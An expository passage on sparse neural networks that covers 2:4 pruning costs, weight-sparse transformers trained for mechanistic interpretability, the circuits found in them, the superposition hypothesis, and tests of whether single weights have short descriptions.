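Patterns of zeros that suit the hardware lose some of the benefit. With two nonzero weights in every four (the 2:4 pattern), the equivalent dense size is 1.56, almost the same as for 50% scattered zeros. With one in every four, it is only 1.62, compared with 2.16 for 75% scattered zeros. The 2:4 pattern does much more damage when imposed on a finished model without retraining. Lu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With the better of two pruning methods, the perplexity of a seven-billion-weight model rose from 5.47 to 6.88 with 50% scattered zeros and to 11.3 with the 2:4 pattern.

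### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made language models far sparser than this, to understand them rather than to speed them up. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

The models are transformers, the usual architecture for language models. Each layer reads from a shared list of numbers, called channels, and adds its results to it. Some layers use attention to move information between tokens, and the rest are ordinary feedforward layers. All the models learned to predict the next token in Python code.

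In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. The gradients stay dense, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, which gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

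To measure how easy a model was to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. They removed units and channels by fixing them at their average values, then counted the remaining edges. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

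The circuit for closing strings has nine edges. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Removing the circuits and leaving the rest of the network unchanged severely reduced performance on the tasks, so the models depended on them.

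Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues found that making a model sparser while keeping the total number of weights fixed gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a lower loss, since each unit then has fewer connections and there are more graphs to choose from. But wider models need more computation, and the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They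 conclude that networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

### Dense networks as compressed sparse networks

Gao and colleagues based their work on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. Under this hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, with many concepts sharing the same units.

Two units can carry three concepts if only one concept is active at a time. For example, concept A could set the units to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions 120 degrees apart. A later ReLU unit can detect A by using the weights (1, 0). Its weighted sum is 1 when A is active and −0.5 when B or C is, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Units with the weights (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) detect B and C in the same way. If A and B are active together, they interfere, and the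 detectors for A and B each output 0.5 instead of 1.

A sparse network could give each concept its own unit. With three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, it has 18 weight slots and 6 nonzero weights. The dense version, with two hidden units, has 12 slots and 10 nonzero weights. A GPU has to process every slot, including those that hold zeros, so the dense version takes less computation despite having more nonzero weights.

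Wider layers can represent more concepts per unit because random directions overlap less as width grows. In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so the layer can represent many more than 1,000 concepts with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

If the hypothesis is right, a dense network is a compact way to run a large sparse graph on hardware that handles dense matrices well. The small circuits in sparse models are consistent with this, but they don't show that dense models compute the same thing in compressed form. To test that, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became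 much more likely to choose the other mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary, and even their sparse models spread some concepts over several units.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description could cover everything a weight does.

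The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 20, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase to 90, the other places account for 10%. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

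The table shows how many nonzero weights passed, first on the text used to write the rule and then reliably on new text. Drori trained the second and third models in 2026 with the same architecture.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

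Many rules that seemed to work on the original text failed on new text, especially for the dense models. Drori's pair of models gives the fairest comparison, because the other two models learned from different kinds of text. In Drori's pair, sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold, but more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no short description that worked on new text. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

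How researchers extract circuits can affect their conclusions too. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses weight-sparse models to study this, because their smaller circuits are easier to extract and compare. It trains dense and sparse models under the same conditions and treats sparsity level as one factor that may change the result.
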